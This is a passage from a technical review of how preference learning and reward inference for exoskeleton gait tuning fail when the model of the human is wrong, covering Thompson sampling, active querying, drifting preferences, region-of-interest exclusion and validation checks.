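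The first theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small bias in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error when a program learns from demonstrations. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the model, yet the program's squared error exceeds half the largest possible. But the proof depends on this person behaving oddly at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

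Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the probabilities of actions vary smoothly with the rewards, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) · (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

where k measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the mismatch halves the bound. Hong and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds and three versions of a game about landing a spacecraft, with simulated people who misjudged the physics, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also built a model of real behaviour from ten people's landings. In every test, a model closer to the person gave a more accurate reward. No similar test with comparisons appears in the paper.

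Fitting the noise level can partly compensate for a bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that it helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with excessive optimism. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating a biased person as just noisy made learning much worse, while assuming the right type of bias was often enough, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

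### How Thompson sampling gets stuck

After a 6–4 score for the wrong gait, Thompson sampling picks the other gait in only 1.8% of trials. Repeating the wrong gait gives the program no new information. It has a 70% chance of not trying the other gait in the next 20 trials, compared with 0.2% if it had assumed the right noise.

Yet the mistake is easy to undo if the program asks about the better gait again. The program gives too much weight to new answers as well, so a net two wins for that gait would bring the odds back to even. Top-two Thompson sampling would ask again, because it keeps testing a challenger however high its confidence. Setting aside a few trials for random gaits would also work. The evidence for both is indirect, since the studies of top-two sampling assume a correct model.

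Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what happens in the long run when a program sees numerical rewards and chooses between two wrong models. The models in this invented example show two of the possible outcomes:

| | Reward of gait 1 | Reward of gait 2 | Recommended gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Model P | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
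| Model Q | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Model R | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model S | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A program with only models P and Q eventually settles on one of them forever, because trying gait 1 supports P, which recommends gait 1, and trying gait 2 supports Q, which recommends gait 2. Early luck decides which model it settles on, and if that is P, the program loses 0.2 in every trial. With R and S, each model overestimates the gait it recommends. Trying gait 1 supports S and trying gait 2 supports R, so the program switches between the gaits forever. In both cases, cumulative regret can grow in proportion to the number of trials. If one model is closer to the truth for both gaits, the program settles on that model, even if the model recommends the worse gait.

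A prior that makes good actions seem too unlikely has a similar effect. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe actions succeed half the time. A risky action may succeed three-quarters of the time, but the prior gives this a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of trials. With 20 trials, that probability is 1 in 400, so the program has at most a 5% chance of ever trying a given risky action. If that action is good, the program averages about 0.25 fewer successes per trial than it would by choosing it.

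Small errors in the assumed noise level may matter less in a short session. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) proves that when actions are nearly equal, a slightly wrong noise variance changes Thompson sampling's regret only slightly. It also notes that in other conditions, setting the variance just below its true value can make a bandit algorithm's regret grow as a power of the number of trials instead of logarithmically.

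### Informative questions that mislead

With information gain, the algorithm keeps querying the person, so it is less likely to get stuck. But it favours queries whose answers could change the posterior a lot, and mistakes in those answers do the most damage. In the four-gait example, it compares D with A because a win for D, though unlikely, would greatly change the estimate of D's reward. If D's true reward is −2, the model gives D a 5% chance of beating A. A wearer who is distracted in one trial out of five, and answers those trials at random, would choose D 14% of the time.

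In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out that an active learner uses its model both to choose the data and to interpret them, so a wrong model harms both steps. Suppose a wearer's reward rises from 0 at the shortest step length to 1 in the middle and falls back to 0 at the longest, but the program assumes a straight line. The two ends are the most informative places to measure a line. A program that tries only those will fit a flat line at 0, with a mean squared error of 0.53. Evenly spread trials would give a flat line at 0.67 and an error of 0.09. A Gaussian process can fit the curve, so this problem is a greater risk for robots that model reward as a weighted sum of a few features.

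Tang and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest ratio of an option's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If gaits that fill 30% of a wearer's day make up 3% of the trials, that ratio is at least 10. Their query rule favours informative questions, questions that resemble later use, and questions likely to offset the model's built-in error. It did better in their experiments than rules based on information alone, although the experiments concerned predicting numerical outcomes. These results are the best support for mixing in some ordinary or random queries.

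*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) suggests a more cautious rule that picks the question giving the most information in the worst case, over all answer models within a set distance of the assumed one. Someone has to choose that distance, and if it is unlimited, the worst-case information is always zero, because the answers might have nothing to do with the rewards.

In simulations with increasingly wrong models, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found that its adaptive rule still had lower regret than choosing questions uniformly at random. However, three existing rules that choose questions by how informative they are consistently did poorly in its tests with discrete options.

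### Preferences that change

A new exoskeleton wearer may dislike long steps at first and enjoy them half an hour later. The usual posterior gives old answers as much weight as new ones. If the wearer prefers short steps in ten comparisons and then changes their mind, the program needs ten answers the other way just to return to even odds. Reducing the weight of every past answer by 10% per trial would cut this to five. But the program would never have more than the equivalent of ten answers to work with, which is a serious loss if the wearer's preferences were stable.

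*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a program that watches someone who is still learning to act well. If the only assumption is that the person's average regret tends to zero, the program can in general infer only their preferred action in each situation. That is enough to recommend a gait, but not to determine how the person feels about the other gaits. With stronger assumptions about how the person chooses, the program can recover the whole reward function.

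Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, argues that real preferences may vary too unpredictably for any fixed model, and allows them to change arbitrarily from round to round. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study regret under such conditions, measuring it by how often an action would beat a randomly chosen opponent. They prove that in the simplest case, with K actions and T rounds, the lowest regret any method can guarantee grows roughly as K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For 15 gaits and 20 trials, ignoring constants, this formula gives 18 out of a possible 20, so a guarantee this general is of little use in a fitting.

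### A region drawn in the wrong place

ROIAL can also wrongly exclude a gait, because it runs no further trials of gaits outside its estimated region of interest. Li and colleagues fixed the label thresholds and both noise levels in advance. In the earlier example, the wearer preferred A to C and labelled C "very bad". With an assumed label noise of 0.5, C remained eligible at λ = 0.45. If the assumed label noise is 0.1 instead, the Laplace approximation gives C a mean of −1.23 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The upper estimate is then −1.08, just below the boundary of −1, so one careless label excludes C. That label also lowers the estimates for similar gaits, which may then be excluded too.

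A badly placed boundary can exclude gait C even when every label is correct. At λ = 0.45, moving b from −1 to 0.5 excludes C before the wearer has tried it, although C has a 9% chance of being the best of the four gaits.

The direct remedy is to try an excluded gait again later in the session. If the wearer calls C "neutral" this time, its mean rises to about −0.45, well inside the region. Two such trials would take 7% of a 30-trial session, and some would be unpleasant. The exoskeleton trials did not test this remedy. A higher λ has a similar effect. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee for a related precaution, in which a program keeps a larger set of candidate models so that it never discards the best one. The guarantee holds only if the best model's error is no larger than the program's target error.

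Held-out validation can detect many of these failures, but it doesn't fix them. Suppose the program predicts the wearer's answers to ten new comparisons, each between gaits that differ by 1, and always picks the gait the wearer truly prefers. If the noise is 0.5, as assumed, six or fewer of the answers will match the predictions only 2% of the time. For the careless wearer, whose noise is 2, this happens 56% of the time. Treating six or fewer matches as a warning would therefore catch the wrong noise level in just over half of the careless wearer's sessions, with few false alarms.

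Validation can't find errors among gaits it doesn't test, such as the predicted "very bad" gaits that ROIAL's trial left out. Including one or two gaits from just outside the region's boundary would test the region itself while sparing the wearer the gaits that are probably worst.
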